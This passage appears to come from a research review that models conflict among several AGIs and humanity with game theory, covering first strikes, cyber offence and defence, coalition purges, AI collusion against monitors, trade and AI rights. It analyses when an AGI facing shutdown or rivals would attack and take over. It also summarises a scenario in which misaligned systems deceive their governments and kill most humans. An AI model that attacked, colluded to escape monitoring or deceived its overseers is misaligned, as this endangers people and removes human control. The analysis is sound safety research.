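Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think the leader's payoff from a successful attack (W) will be much larger than its payoff from not attacking (N), because a surviving rival may obstruct the leader or overtake it. They think the payoff from a failed attack (F) will be somewhat below N, because failure wastes resources and may lead to sanctions or retaliation. If W is 100, N is 50 and F is 40, a 17% chance of victory is enough to justify an attack. If failure means destruction and F is 0, the leader needs a 50% chance. More rivals could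 therefore deter an attack just by making failure worse for the leader, since more parties could join in the sanctions.

When either system may attack, the laggard still has little reason to. Its attack beats a defending leader only if AT + LT < DT, and the laggard has no defence against a first strike while it prepares.

This changes the calculation for an AGI that does not know whether it is ahead. It might be sure that the gap is six months but only 50% confident that it is the one ahead. Its attack is then less likely to succeed and it is more likely to be attacked, so defence becomes more attractive. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think additional AGIs strengthen both effects. An attacker has to split its resources between more targets, must win another race for each one, and may be defeated by any system that started earlier. A defender also has more potential attackers to guard against.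 They conclude that having more AGIs makes a unipolar outcome less likely.

The argument about separate races depends on how different the rivals are. If attack and defence times are the same for all of them and the leader can strike everyone at once, a leader that can beat its nearest rival can beat them all, because the others are further behind. Extra rivals make a first strike harder if they shorten the leader's lead over the nearest one, stretch the attacker's resources or force it to prepare a separate attack for each target. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore recommend variety among AGIs, although they warn that it might prevent developers from using one method to align them all. Copies of a single model would provide very little variety.

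The conclusion also depends on defence working. In the version with many agents, the draft assumes that a completed defence stops attacks from every source. But suppose an AGI expects its nine rivals to attack and thinks any defence it builds will be too late. If each of the ten is equally likely to be first, attacking gives it a one-in-ten chance of surviving, which is better than none. Uncertainty about who is ahead would then not deter it from attacking.

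Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that more projects would also make humanity less likely to decide against building power-seeking AGIs at all, and make existing ones harder to find and disable. Their model leaves out both drawbacks. The two also doubt that the model fits a conflict between AGIs and humans, because humans have no takeoff or lag, and defeating them would probably look more like a conventional war.

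### An illustration with several rivals

Saklakov's example shows how rivals can make an attack less likely to succeed but more tempting. For his patient AGI, which earns r per step and faces a 1% shutdown risk, peace is worth 50.25r and a takeover that is free and certain to succeed is worth 99r.

Suppose, as an illustration, that a takeover also requires defeating n rivals, that the AGI has an independent 0.92 chance of beating each, and that failure means destruction. Attacking is then worth 99r × 0.92ⁿ. If the rivals pose no threat while the peace lasts, the AGI does better by attacking when it faces eight rivals, but not nine.

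But if each rival adds an independent 1% risk per step of destroying the AGI, peace is worth r / (1 − 0.99ⁿ⁺²), which falls quickly as n grows.

| Rivals | Value of attacking | Value of peace if rivals are harmless | Value of peace if each rival adds a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99r | 50.25r | 50.25r |
| 8 | 50.8r | 50.25r | 10.5r |
| 9 | 46.7r | 50.25r | 9.6r |
| 42 | 2.98r | 50.25r | 2.80r |
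| 43 | 2.745r | 50.25r | 2.749r |

With this added danger, attacking is again the AGI's better option when it has nine rivals, and it remains so until there are 43. With that many rivals, the AGI expects to lose almost everything whether or not it attacks, so the appeal of peace has little to do with its restraint.

A reliable defence against rivals would restore the value of peace to 50.25r and lower the threshold back to nine. If it also prevented humans from shutting down the AGI, attacking would never be the better choice, as in Saklakov's model when the shutdown risk is zero.

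Having many rivals may not deter a more capable AGI. If the AGI's chance of beating each rival rises from 0.92 to 0.99, it takes 68 harmless rivals to deter it instead of nine. Whether attacks on different rivals succeed or fail independently matters even more. If a single method of attack works either on every rival or on none, the AGI's chance of total victory stays at 0.92 and attacking is worth about 91r, however many rivals there are.

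One reason to doubt independence is that the 0.92 in the Lag-Attack-Defense example came almost entirely from the belief that the lag would be longer than an attack takes. If attacks turn out to be that quick, they will probably be quick against every rival that started late.

### How the balance between offence and defence scales

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect attack to be quicker than defence, partly because research on cyber security suggests that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little. Some of the same research suggests that this advantage reverses when both invest a lot. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, model an attacker looking for "zero days", software flaws that the defender does not know about. A system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds and patches D, both at random. The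 attacker can then expect to have

A(N − D) / N

flaws that it can use. With ten flaws, it has 0.9 on average if each side finds one, 2.5 if each finds five, 0.9 again if each finds nine, and none if each finds all ten. At first the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker gains from extra effort on both sides. Later the defender has patched so much that there is little left to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

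They find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. Small armies leave gaps along a border where an attacker can concentrate its forces, while large ones can fill the whole front.

In the model, better tools for finding flaws have the same effect as more effort by both sides. More capable AI would therefore help attackers at first and defenders eventually, even a defender that is behind. Suppose there are ten flaws, and the attacker always finds twice as many as the defender until it has found them all. The number it can use peaks at five, when the defender has found five, then falls to zero as the defender finds the rest.

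This seems to contradict the result that faster systems favour the leader. The results differ because Garfinkel and Dafoe's model leaves out time. A laggard that has patched everything is safe however far ahead its rival is, but patching takes time, and a fixed lag gives a faster attacker more chance to strike first. Capability therefore protects the laggard only if it can finish patching before an attack is ready.

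Several rivals can speed this up by sharing patches. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat everyone with an interest in fixing a system as one defender, so the rivals' patches count together. Suppose an attacker finds five of the ten flaws. If a rival has patched one flaw on its own, the attacker has 4.5 usable flaws left on average. If five rivals with the same software each find a different flaw and share the patches, the average falls to 2.5. But each remaining flaw would let the attacker into all five systems.

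The model also assumes that no new flaws appear during the contest. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defence would clearly win in the long run if defenders could find most flaws faster than new ones appeared. They add that automated tools may lead both sides to the same flaws, which would also help defenders.

For some weapons, there may never be a stage at which defence gains from both sides adding more. If each interceptor has a fixed chance of hitting its missile, doubling both the missiles and the interceptors doubles the number of missiles that get through. Software has a finite list of flaws to fix, but missiles can approach a target along too many paths for interceptors to block them all, and the interceptors would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe think large drone swarms might fill the space around a target, but they are unsure.

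Weak missile defence also leaves the attacker open to retaliation, so it does not necessarily make a first strike attractive. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. States can isolate their nuclear command systems from outside networks, and it would be very hard to disable a whole arsenal before its owner noticed. The threat of retaliation therefore protects nuclear-armed states and perhaps the AI systems they defend, but it offers little protection to an AGI that nobody would retaliate for.

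If the advantage shifts gradually from offence to defence, outcomes might also get worse before they improve. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when offence has a moderate one. In that middle range, deterrence requires many weapons, and the wars that still occur are large. When offence has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be quick and less destructive. But even a quick war could be disastrous for an AGI if its rival could permanently disable it.

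### Which side AI helps more in cyber security

Evidence from 2025 and early 2026 does not show which part of the curve current AI is on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that it is uncertain whether AI benefits attackers or defenders more. Attackers have mostly used AI to speed up or enlarge familiar kinds of attack. Recorded attacks have increased, perhaps partly because defenders have become better at detecting them.

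An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives one argument that attackers have the advantage and one that defenders do. An attacker may need only one serious flaw, while a defender has to fix them all to be sure of safety. But an attack usually takes several steps, and the defender may notice any of them. The update also warns that AI coding assistants can introduce new flaws into widely used software, which would violate Garfinkel and Dafoe's assumption that the list of flaws is fixed.

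It also reports a result from a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. An AI system found 77% of the artificial flaws in 54 million lines of code and patched 61%. After that patching, an attacker that independently found 77% of the flaws could use about 30% of the original total. An attacker that found exactly the same flaws as the defender could use only the 16% that the defender had found but not patched. Real flaws may be harder to find than artificial ones, but the figures show why patching matters as much as discovery.

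Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, set AI agents against each other in 23 matches. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable machines and had 15 minutes to protect their own machine and break into the other team's. Each team ran one attacking and one defending agent, both based on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025. Defenders patched at least one flaw in 54.3% of cases, while attackers gained access in 28.3%, a statistically significant difference.

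The defenders' lead disappeared under stricter definitions of success. They patched a flaw and kept the service fully available in 23.9% of cases, and did so without any intrusion in 15.2%. Neither figure differed significantly from the attackers' 28.3%, but with only 46 team results, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

The set-up favoured defence in one respect, because defenders had full administrative access to their machines while attackers started with only a network address. Some of the researchers also work for the company behind the software that ran the agents. More importantly, both teams started at the same moment, so the experiment provides little evidence about a leader that can attack before its rival has begun to defend itself.

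Defenders may also fail to use the tools that would protect them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that there are no standard ways to check the quality of AI security tools, which slows their adoption in critical sectors, while attackers can use whatever works. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the later, defensive stage of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve arrives only if organisations invest in defence. In their formula, an attacker can use every flaw it finds if the defender patches nothing. An AGI that feared its rivals would have good reason to patch its own software, but the companies that supply its power and hardware might not patch theirs.

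## Which coalitions form and how many contenders survive

In a two-player game, nobody can form an alliance, switch sides or gain from a war between two others. The Lag-Attack-Defense model allows for more rivals, but each still attacks or defends alone. When three or more players can join forces, the outcome depends on how many can keep fighting and on whether allies can trust each other after they win.

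### How many can afford to fight

Economists often model conflict as a contest in which players spend effort to improve their chances of winning a prize. The best-known version comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. If player i spends xᵢ, its chance of winning is

xᵢᵐ / (x₁ᵐ + x₂ᵐ + … + x_Nᵐ)

The exponent m measures how decisive effort is. A player that spends twice as much as its only rival wins 67% of the time if m is 1 and 80% of the time if m is 2. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007) explain in *Economics of Conflict* that a higher m means less noise, so luck matters less.

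Suppose N identical players compete for a prize of 100 and m is 1. Each adds effort until another unit would raise its expected winnings by less than one unit, which happens at 100(N − 1)/N². Total effort is 50 with two players, 90 with ten and 99 with a hundred. Each player's average gain, net of effort, is 25, 1 or 0.01. Everyone can stay in the contest, but the combined effort of a large group nearly equals the value of the prize.

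When m is above 1, some players do better to stay out. Each active player would spend 100m(N − 1)/N² for expected winnings of 100/N, so it at least breaks even only if

N ≤ m / (m − 1)

This limit allows up to 11 active players at m = 1.1, six at 1.2, three at 1.5 and two at 2. With three players at m = 1.5, each spends 33.3 and gains nothing on average. There is also an equilibrium at m = 1.5 with two active players, where each spends 37.5 and gains 12.5 on average, and a third would lose by joining. The limit applies when players choose fixed amounts. If they randomise, more of them may take part some of the time.

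The formula does not determine which of several identical players stay out, but who moves first can. *A General Analysis of Rent-Seeking Games* (Perez-Castrillo and Verdier, 1992) describes all the equilibria in which players do not randomise and discusses when a leader can pre-empt its rivals. At m = 1.5, a leader that visibly commits 53 makes entry unprofitable for any number of rivals and keeps 47. At m = 1, it would have to commit the whole 100. More decisive conflict therefore reduces the number of contenders and increases the reward for moving first.

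Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, reaches a similar conclusion about anarchy, by which he means a system where participants seize and defend resources with no authority above them. His contestants also divide their effort between fighting and production. Anarchy lasts only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns (a low enough m) and everyone's income stays above the minimum needed to survive. Otherwise it may give way to hierarchy or formless disorder.

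The income condition can limit how many contenders survive even when conflict is not very decisive. In the Tullock contest at m = 1, each of N players gains 100/N². If each needs at least 2 to keep running, at most seven can survive.

### Does capability make conflict more decisive?

If every system becomes ten times stronger, the odds in a Tullock contest stay the same, because only the ratio of the systems' strengths matters. At m = 1, a system with 11 units of strength has a 52% chance of beating one with 10, and the same chance if the figures are 110 and 100. Greater capability reduces the number of contenders in this model only if it raises m or benefits some systems more than others.

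Another common formula uses the difference in capability between the two sides. The stronger side's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−kd)), where d is its lead and k is a constant. With k at 0.5, a lead of 11 to 10 gives the stronger side a 62% chance of winning. If both sides' capability grows tenfold, to 110 and 100, that chance rises to more than 99%.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that the two formulas can come from different kinds of luck. The ratio matters if luck multiplies each side's strength, and the difference matters if luck adds a random amount that does not grow with the forces involved. A single unpredictable flaw that disables a whole system might act like a multiplier. Many small accidents that average out over a large force would be closer to an added amount, so general growth in capability could favor either formula.

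Unequal growth is more clearly dangerous for a weak player. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026) points out that a contest with several players, unlike a two-player contest, can have an equilibrium in which some of them spend nothing.

According to *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation*, the weakest of three players drops out if its relative cost (its cost per unit of effort divided by the value it puts on the prize) is higher than the other two players' relative costs combined.

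If humanity faces k equally efficient AIs at m = 1, it stays in the contest only if its relative cost is less than k/(k − 1) times theirs. Against one AI, it always makes some effort, however poor its chances. Against two, it drops out once its cost is twice theirs, and against ten, once its cost is 11% higher. If humanity were fighting for survival, it might value the prize more than the AIs do, which would lower its relative cost, but only if it had the resources to spend. The model also assumes that a contender who drops out loses only the prize, but humans could not safely drop out if the prize included farmland or the power supply.

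### When an alliance is worth joining

An alliance has to divide whatever it wins. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a two-stage contest in which groups compete for a prize and the members of the winning group then fight over it. If a group of n members wins a prize worth 100, each member ends up with only 100/n² after that fight.

With three equal players at m = 1, each gains 11.1 if none of them ally. If two ally, each can expect only 25 from a joint victory, so neither contributes much. Together they spend 4 against the outsider's 16 and win 20% of the time. Each ally gains 3 on average if they split that spending evenly, while the outsider gains 64.

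A binding promise to share the prize equally raises each ally's gain to 11.1, the same as it would get competing alone, but each still leaves some of the work to the other. If the allies can also commit to a joint level of effort, they act as one player and gain 12.5 each. The outsider then gains 25, more than twice what it got against two separate rivals.

Alliances become more attractive as m, the decisiveness of conflict, rises. At m = 1.5, three separate players gain nothing, but if two promise to share the prize, each of them gains about 5.8. Garfinkel and Skaperdas cite a three-player model in which allies are strictly better off only if their combined effort counts for more than the sum of their separate efforts, which here means an m above 1. If capability raises m, it therefore gives AIs a reason to ally and also reduces the number that can survive as contenders.

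### Who survives the next purge

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), by Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, models which alliances last in regimes whose members can remove each other by force and cannot make binding promises. Each player has a fixed amount of power. Under majority rule, any group with more than half of the total power can eliminate everyone else, and part of that group can then do the same to the rest. Players want above all to survive, and then to hold as large a share of the remaining power as possible.

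The solution starts with small groups and works upwards. A single player is stable, but two players with nearly equal power are not, because the slightly stronger one has more than half the power and eliminates the other. With three, any two could eliminate the third, but the stronger of the two would then eliminate the weaker. The weaker player therefore refuses to join, and all three survive.

Now suppose four players have powers of 100, 101, 102 and 103. Three of them can safely eliminate the fourth, because a group of three is stable. Each player prefers weaker partners, which leave it a larger share of power, so the three weakest unite and remove the strongest. Groups of five and six also shrink to three. A group of seven survives, because three members are not a majority and any group of four, five or six would face another purge. The next stable size is 15.

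These sizes depend on how large a majority a purge requires. If it required more than 60% of the power, the stable sizes for nearly equal players would be 1, 2, 4 and 7. A group of three would no longer be safe, because two members could eliminate the third and neither could then eliminate the other. Under either rule, adding a player can make a stable group unstable, and adding more can make it stable again.

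Humanity could survive in this model despite being much weaker than any AI. The table applies majority rule to some illustrative cases.

| Power of the AIs | Power of humanity | Who remains |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | the AI |
| 10 and 10.4 | 1 | both AIs and humanity |
| 100 and 104 | 1 | the stronger AI |
| 10, 10.4 and 11.5 | 1 | the two weaker AIs and humanity |
| 100, 104 and 115 | 1 | the three AIs |

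In the second case, neither AI has a majority, and the weaker one needs humanity's help to outweigh the stronger. In the fourth, the two weaker AIs prefer humanity to the strongest AI as a partner because humanity claims so little power. Both cases require humanity's power to exceed the gap between the opposing AIs. When all the AIs become ten times stronger, that gap grows from 0.4 to 4, which is more than humanity's power.

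The result also depends on the AIs being separate players. If the AIs with powers of 10 and 10.4 were copies with the same goals, they would act as one player with a power of 20.4 and would not need humanity. The model assumes that purges use up no resources, whereas the contest models suggest that fighting could use up much of the gain. Large losses from fighting would protect weak members, as well as a dangerous AI that the others wanted to remove.

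### Whether AIs would unite against humans

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that people could use many highly capable systems without those systems uniting against them. Developers can give systems different training, information and tasks, restrict communication between them, and have them criticise each other's proposals. A conspiracy would then require every system able to expose it to stay silent, including any that would gain by speaking up. That silence is harder to maintain when the systems are more numerous and more varied.

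This argument is weaker when the systems are less independent. If each of nine monitors has an independent 10% chance of exposing a plot, the plot goes undetected 39% of the time. If the monitors are copies that always act alike, it goes undetected 90% of the time. Kohli's nine models had 2.18 effective votes, and if we use that as a rough guide to the number of independent monitors, the plot goes undetected 79% of the time.

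Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects superintelligences to cooperate and leave humans out. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that 20 superintelligences with different goals could reason about each other's code well enough to coordinate, but humans could not take part because they could not reliably check that code. He and his colleague Nate Soares defend the same broad view of the danger in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

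Yudkowsky thinks Drexler's safeguards fail once systems can coordinate without obvious messages and no longer need the rewards that humans offer for exposing a plot. Before then, Drexler's approach can still help, because a system built for a limited task need not have lasting goals of its own, and without them it has little to gain from joining a conspiracy. People could also use such systems to strengthen their defences before more dangerous ones appear. How much this helps depends on whether developers keep building limited systems when more autonomous ones are more profitable.

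In the ruling-coalition model, distrust between AIs protects humans only in some configurations. Without binding promises, two nearly equal AIs cannot safely eliminate humanity, because one of them would be eliminated next. This supports Drexler's claim that distrust makes collusion fragile. But three nearly equal AIs that are far stronger than humanity can eliminate it without trusting each other, because each AI needs each of the others for protection against the third.

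If AIs can make binding agreements, even the two-AI case becomes dangerous. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes such an agreement in one of its two endings. Misaligned American and Chinese systems negotiate what their governments believe is a peace treaty. The systems design a joint successor, Consensus-1, whose real purpose is to pursue a compromise between their goals, and it later kills nearly all humans. Because Consensus-1 replaces both systems, neither has to fear that the other will betray it after humanity is gone.

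In the scenario's other ending, the American system is aligned, and the Chinese system secretly sides with it against the Chinese government. A deal between AIs can therefore help some humans if one of the AIs represents their interests. The scenario is a detailed story rather than evidence that such deals are feasible, and it depends on the systems finding a way to bind themselves to the deal.

### One aligned system in ten

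Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer many AGIs to one when each has a 10% chance of being aligned. They argue that humans may survive if a "critical mass" of systems is aligned, and that even if most are not, humans may have influence as part of a coalition, as small states do in international alliances.

Whether humans do better with many AGIs than with one depends on the size of that critical mass. If each of 100 AGIs has an independent 10% chance of being aligned, there is about a 98% chance that at least five are aligned, but only about a 0.2% chance that at least 20 are. If humans need a fifth of the systems on their side, they would do much better with a single AGI that has a 10% chance of being aligned. With three AGIs, the chance that at least one is aligned is 27%, and the chance that a majority is aligned is under 3%.

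Having many systems also offers less protection if they share the same flaws. If one training method leaves either all 100 aligned or none, the chance that any are aligned is still 10%, the same as for a single system. Variety among the systems, which makes collusion harder, would also raise the chance that at least one is aligned.

Suppose the aligned tenth has to fight the rest, and each side's effort is proportional to its numbers. If the misaligned systems unite, the aligned ones win 25% of the time at m = 0.5, 10% at m = 1 (no better than the original gamble), and only 1.2% at m = 2. If the misaligned systems instead split into nine equal groups that fight separately, the aligned group wins 10% of the time whatever m is. When conflict is decisive, having many systems therefore helps only if the aligned ones can coexist with the misaligned ones or win some of them over.

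Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also mention that aligned systems may be slightly less capable because of the constraints they operate under, which is known as the "alignment tax". In a contest, this would reduce their chances further. In the ruling-coalition model it could save them, since the weakest three of four nearly equal players eliminate the strongest. But that protection fails if the constraints leave them too weak for their support to decide which of the others wins. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect any AGI that survives to eventually become superintelligent through self-improvement, so small early differences might not stay small.

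The main reservation is the danger of a long war between AIs, which is hard to separate from the conditions that let many systems survive. When m is low, no contender can easily eliminate the others, so none can easily end a war by winning it. In the Tullock contest at m = 1, a hundred equal contenders together spend the equivalent of 99% of the prize on fighting, and the resources they use could include energy and land that humans need.

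The two accept that a lasting risk of war could make a one-time gamble on a single AGI safer. If humans could otherwise live safely among many AGIs but faced a 1% yearly risk of dying in a war between them, their chance of survival would fall below 10% after about 230 years. At 0.1% a year, this would take about 2,300 years. A single aligned AGI that prevented such wars would carry no comparable yearly risk. The longer the future people care about, therefore, the more peaceful a world of many AGIs has to be to remain the better choice.

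## Whether AI systems still need humans, and each other, as they improve

Peace is an equilibrium in the deep-integration and early lab games because an AGI that attacked would lose something it needs. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein propose using the law to create more of that dependence by letting AGIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations already can.

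### How contracts change the baseline game

Salib and Goldstein doubt that a right not to be shut down would keep the peace, because it only moves value from humans to the AGI. In the baseline game, humans who attack a passive AGI get 5000 and it gets 0. If rights shift 1500 of this to the AGI, humans exploit it for 3500, and it prefers its 1500 to the 1000 it would get from war. But if humans got 3999 instead of 5000 by attacking a passive AGI, no such transfer would work. The AGI would need more than 1000, which would leave humans with less than the 3000 they get by leaving it alone.

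Trade creates value rather than transferring it, but it needs enforcement. Without a court, a buyer and a seller face a small prisoner's dilemma. Each gains 3 if both keep the deal and 1 if neither does. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 5 and the victim gains nothing. If a court makes the cheat pay compensation, both end up with 2, so each does best to keep the deal.

No court could enforce a contract not to go to war, since the winner might destroy the courts. But courts can enforce small deals, such as trading a vaccine design for computing time, and the two sides can make thousands of them. If each deal is worth 3 to a side, then after 1,667 deals that side has gained more than the 5,000 it could get by attacking.

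| | AGI attacks | AGI trades |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| Humans trade | 0, 5000 | more than 5000 each |

This is a stag hunt, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, so war is still an equilibrium. If trade is worth V in total to each side, the trust formula says each must believe the other will keep the peace with a probability of at least 1000/(V − 4000). That threshold is 99.9% if the two sides expect 1,667 exchanges, 50% if they expect 2,000, and about 17% if they expect 3,333.

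Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and suggest that it would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed for trade to be worth more than attacking. But if each exchange is worth 0.1% less than the one before, no number is enough, because even an endless series is worth only 3000, compared with 5000 for attacking. This may matter little in practice, because many exchanges fit into a year. An AGI that discounts the future by 5% a year needs only 84 exchanges annually for trade to be the better choice.

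The model's payoff from attacking is a more serious problem, because the winner collects 5000 once and then earns nothing. Real power stations and factories would keep producing for whoever seized them. If the captured resources returned 0.1% of their value in the time one exchange takes, the winner would earn 5 in that time instead of the 3 from trading, and trading would never catch up.

Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade restrains violence between people. Hindus and Muslims have less conflict today in Indian cities where they have a history of trading with each other. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But neither case involved a group that was about to become better than the other at everything.

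Rights could also make an AGI more dangerous, because it could spend its earnings on computing power, influence or weapons. Salib and Goldstein think rights would raise the overall risk only if an AGI used them to grow so strong that it no longer feared war or gained from trade. They would deny AGIs any right to self-improvement, unsupervised copying or privacy, and fine them heavily for breaking the rules, though fines work only while an AGI still needs what its money can buy.

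### Comparative advantage and the cost of living

The proposal fails if humans have nothing to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to eventually become better than people at every valuable task, but they argue that trade could continue because of comparative advantage. A party has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less than others would by doing it.

Suppose an AI can use a day on one chip either to produce 100 units of research or to direct robots that service 10 racks of servers. A person can produce one unit of research or service two racks in a day. The AI is better at both, but it gives up 10 units of research for each rack it services, while the person gives up only half a unit. Both gain if the AI gives the person any amount between half a unit and 10 units per rack. If five people service the 10 racks for 3 units per rack, the AI can produce 100 more units of research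 and give them 30, when they could have produced only 5 themselves.

Salib and Goldstein suggest that more powerful AIs generally have more to gain from such deals. This holds if an AI improves faster at its most valuable work than at the work it might hire people for. If it becomes ten times better at research alone, it would pay up to 100 units per rack. If it becomes ten times better at both research and servicing racks, the most it would pay stays at 10. If better robots let it service 200 racks a day with no gain in research, servicing a rack itself costs it only half a unit, so it has no reason to hire anyone.

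Even when both sides gain from trade, a person may not earn enough to live on. Suppose the land and energy that keep one person alive could instead run a chip for 0.05 days. At first, a person who services two racks saves the AI 0.2 days of chip time, so employing people is worthwhile. As the AI gets better at both tasks, the saving shrinks, but people need as much food as before. The saving can therefore fall below 0.05 days, and employing people is then no longer worthwhile.

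| AI's speed at both tasks | Highest price per rack | Chip time saved by one person's work | Chip time the person's upkeep could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 10 | 0.20 days | 0.05 days |
| 4 times | 10 | 0.05 days | 0.05 days |
| 10 times | 10 | 0.02 days | 0.05 days |

When the AI works at ten times its original speed, a person can earn at most 20 units a day, but the land and energy the person needs to stay alive are worth 50 to the AI, so the person could not outbid it for them.

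The example assumes that the AI could turn the resources that sustain a person into computing. Salib and Goldstein point out that people do not need specialised chips, so an AI short of chips but with plenty of energy would lose little by sharing the energy. They concede that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. They suggest that a very capable AI could build fusion reactors and then be short of chips again. But it could also build more chip factories, and then it could again run short of energy.

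An AI that gains from trade may gain still more from theft. Let L be the value of human labor to it and C the cost of removing humans. Let M be everything it gives up by living with them, including wages and the resources they keep for themselves. Peace is better for the AI only if

M ≤ L + C

In the original version of the example, a person's labor is worth 20 units a day to the AI. The AI pays the person 6, and the person's home, land and share of the power supply would be worth another 30 to it, so M is 36. If removing people would cost the equivalent of 10 units per person per day, L + C is 30. This is less than M, so the AI does better by attacking, even though it gains 14 units a day from each person it employs.

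### When AIs can buy from each other

Contract rights would also let AIs trade among themselves. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu et al., 2026) models an economy in which each agent, human or AI, divides its money in fixed shares between its own products and those of others. The total amount of money never changes. Each agent chooses its shares to maximize its long-run utility per period, which depends on how much it gets for each dollar and how many dollars come back to it.

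With two agents, suppose A spends a share p of its money on B's products, and B spends a share q on A's. In the long run, A holds q/(p + q) of the money. If A gets utility a per dollar from its own products and b from B's, its utility per period is

q[pb + (1 − p)a] / (p + q)

Suppose B spends everything on A, so q is 1. If A also spends everything on B, each ends up with half the money and A gets b/2. If A buys only from itself, it ends up with all the money and gets a. A therefore buys from B only if b is at least 2a. Unless each agent at least doubles its utility per dollar by buying from the other, the only equilibrium is no trade.

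When a is 1 and b is 1.8 for both agents, the game is another prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 0.9 if both trade fully, but an agent that stops buying while the other continues gets 1. If neither buys, each gets 0.5. When b is 2.2, full trade gives each agent 1.1, and the game becomes a stag hunt.

Cai and colleagues then consider two powerful AIs and two less capable humans, and assume that every buyer gets more per dollar from either AI than from either human. A powerful AI would never buy from a human, because by buying from itself it gets more per dollar and also keeps the money. Any money the humans spent on the AIs would therefore never come back to them, so in equilibrium the humans do not buy from the AIs either. The economy splits in two, and the AIs contribute nothing to the humans.

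This result depends heavily on the fixed payoffs per dollar. If humans sold less, they would normally cut their prices, and a dollar spent on them would buy more. Assuming that AIs always offer better value therefore rules out comparative advantage from the start. That assumption is more plausible if people cannot cut their prices far enough without starving. At ten times the original speed in the server example, an AI would pay a person at most 20 units a day, but the person's upkeep would cost 50.

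The model also has no discounting, so a one-time benefit adds nothing to long-run utility. Someone who spent all their money on an AI's cure for cancer would have a long-run utility of zero, however many years of life the cure added. Cai and colleagues leave discounting, a growing money supply and different kinds of products to future work, and they omit any income humans might get from owning or taxing AIs.

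If the result did hold, the humans would be no worse off than if the AIs did not exist, because the two human agents could still trade with each other. But the model contains no land or energy for the two economies to compete over, and AIs that did not need human customers might still want the land that humans farm.

### Beating a person and beating a team

An AI that is better than each individual person may still need people, because people work in teams. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, models this with an economy of six coders, six writers and two coordinators. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, a writer scores the reverse, and a coordinator scores 1 at both but helps others work together. A team's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores in the two skills, so one weak skill lowers it sharply. A coder or writer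 alone has a competence of 1.8, while a team with equal numbers of coders and writers has 5. An AI that scored 3 at both skills would beat any of these people working alone but not a balanced team.

If the AI scores above 9 at both skills, no human team can match its competence, because a team's average cannot be higher than its best member's score. Imas and colleagues treat coordination separately because it determines how large a firm can grow before adding workers lowers output per worker. At a coordination score of 0.75, output per worker is highest in a firm of six. Above 1, output per worker keeps rising as the firm grows.

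These differences affect firms and wages in distinct ways. In the main example, a copy of the AI costs 1 to run, and a person who does not work for a firm has an alternative worth 0.25. Some firms sell to a market large enough to buy everything they produce, while others sell to a small market.

- Without AI, coders and writers earn 4.15 and coordinators 2.41.
- An AI that matches the average person working alone leaves everyone in work but lowers these wages to 2.90 and 1.30. AI firms have about seven copies each.
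- An AI that beats every person at both skills, but still coordinates imperfectly, lowers wages to 0.39 for coders and writers and 0.48 for coordinators. AI firms stay about the same size.
- If the AI's coordination score rises above 1, a single giant AI firm takes over the large market. Coders and writers still find work in the small one, even when the AI also beats them at both skills, but then the coordinators lose their jobs.

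In this example, people keep some jobs because they will work for as little as 0.25, which can still make them worth hiring for a superhuman AI. They would not be worth hiring if they needed 1 to live on. Imas and colleagues show that when AI is better than every possible human team at every skill, including coordination, firms use only AI if a copy costs no more than the lowest wage people will accept.

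Raising the alternative to 1 also shows that jobs can vanish suddenly. In one case, where the AI coordinates almost as well as the best people, a mixed firm gradually replaces its human specialists as the AI's two skills rise from 3 to 3.3. In another, both skills stay at 4 while coordination improves. All 12 specialists have work until the AI's coordination score reaches about 0.85, when AI-only firms become cheaper and all 12 lose their jobs. These workers would get little warning, because the AI would not have become any better at their tasks.

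Current systems seem to be well below the threshold for giant firms. Imas and colleagues cite estimates that doubling the number of AI agents on a task raises output by roughly 40 to 60%, although these ignore the value of finishing sooner. They stress that their results are not forecasts. Their model assumes, favourably to humans, that demand for products does not fall when people lose their wages, and that the AIs are rented machines that own nothing and cannot attack.

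The same reasoning about teams suggests that AIs with different strengths would need each other, which could help keep the peace. But AI skills are easier to capture than human ones. An AI that seized a rival's weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, could run copies of it for the cost of the computing, whereas a human expert's skills are lost if the expert dies. Mutual dependence would therefore protect AIs less than it protects humans, unless each AI could keep its weights secure or destroy them before capture.

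### Losing influence without an attack

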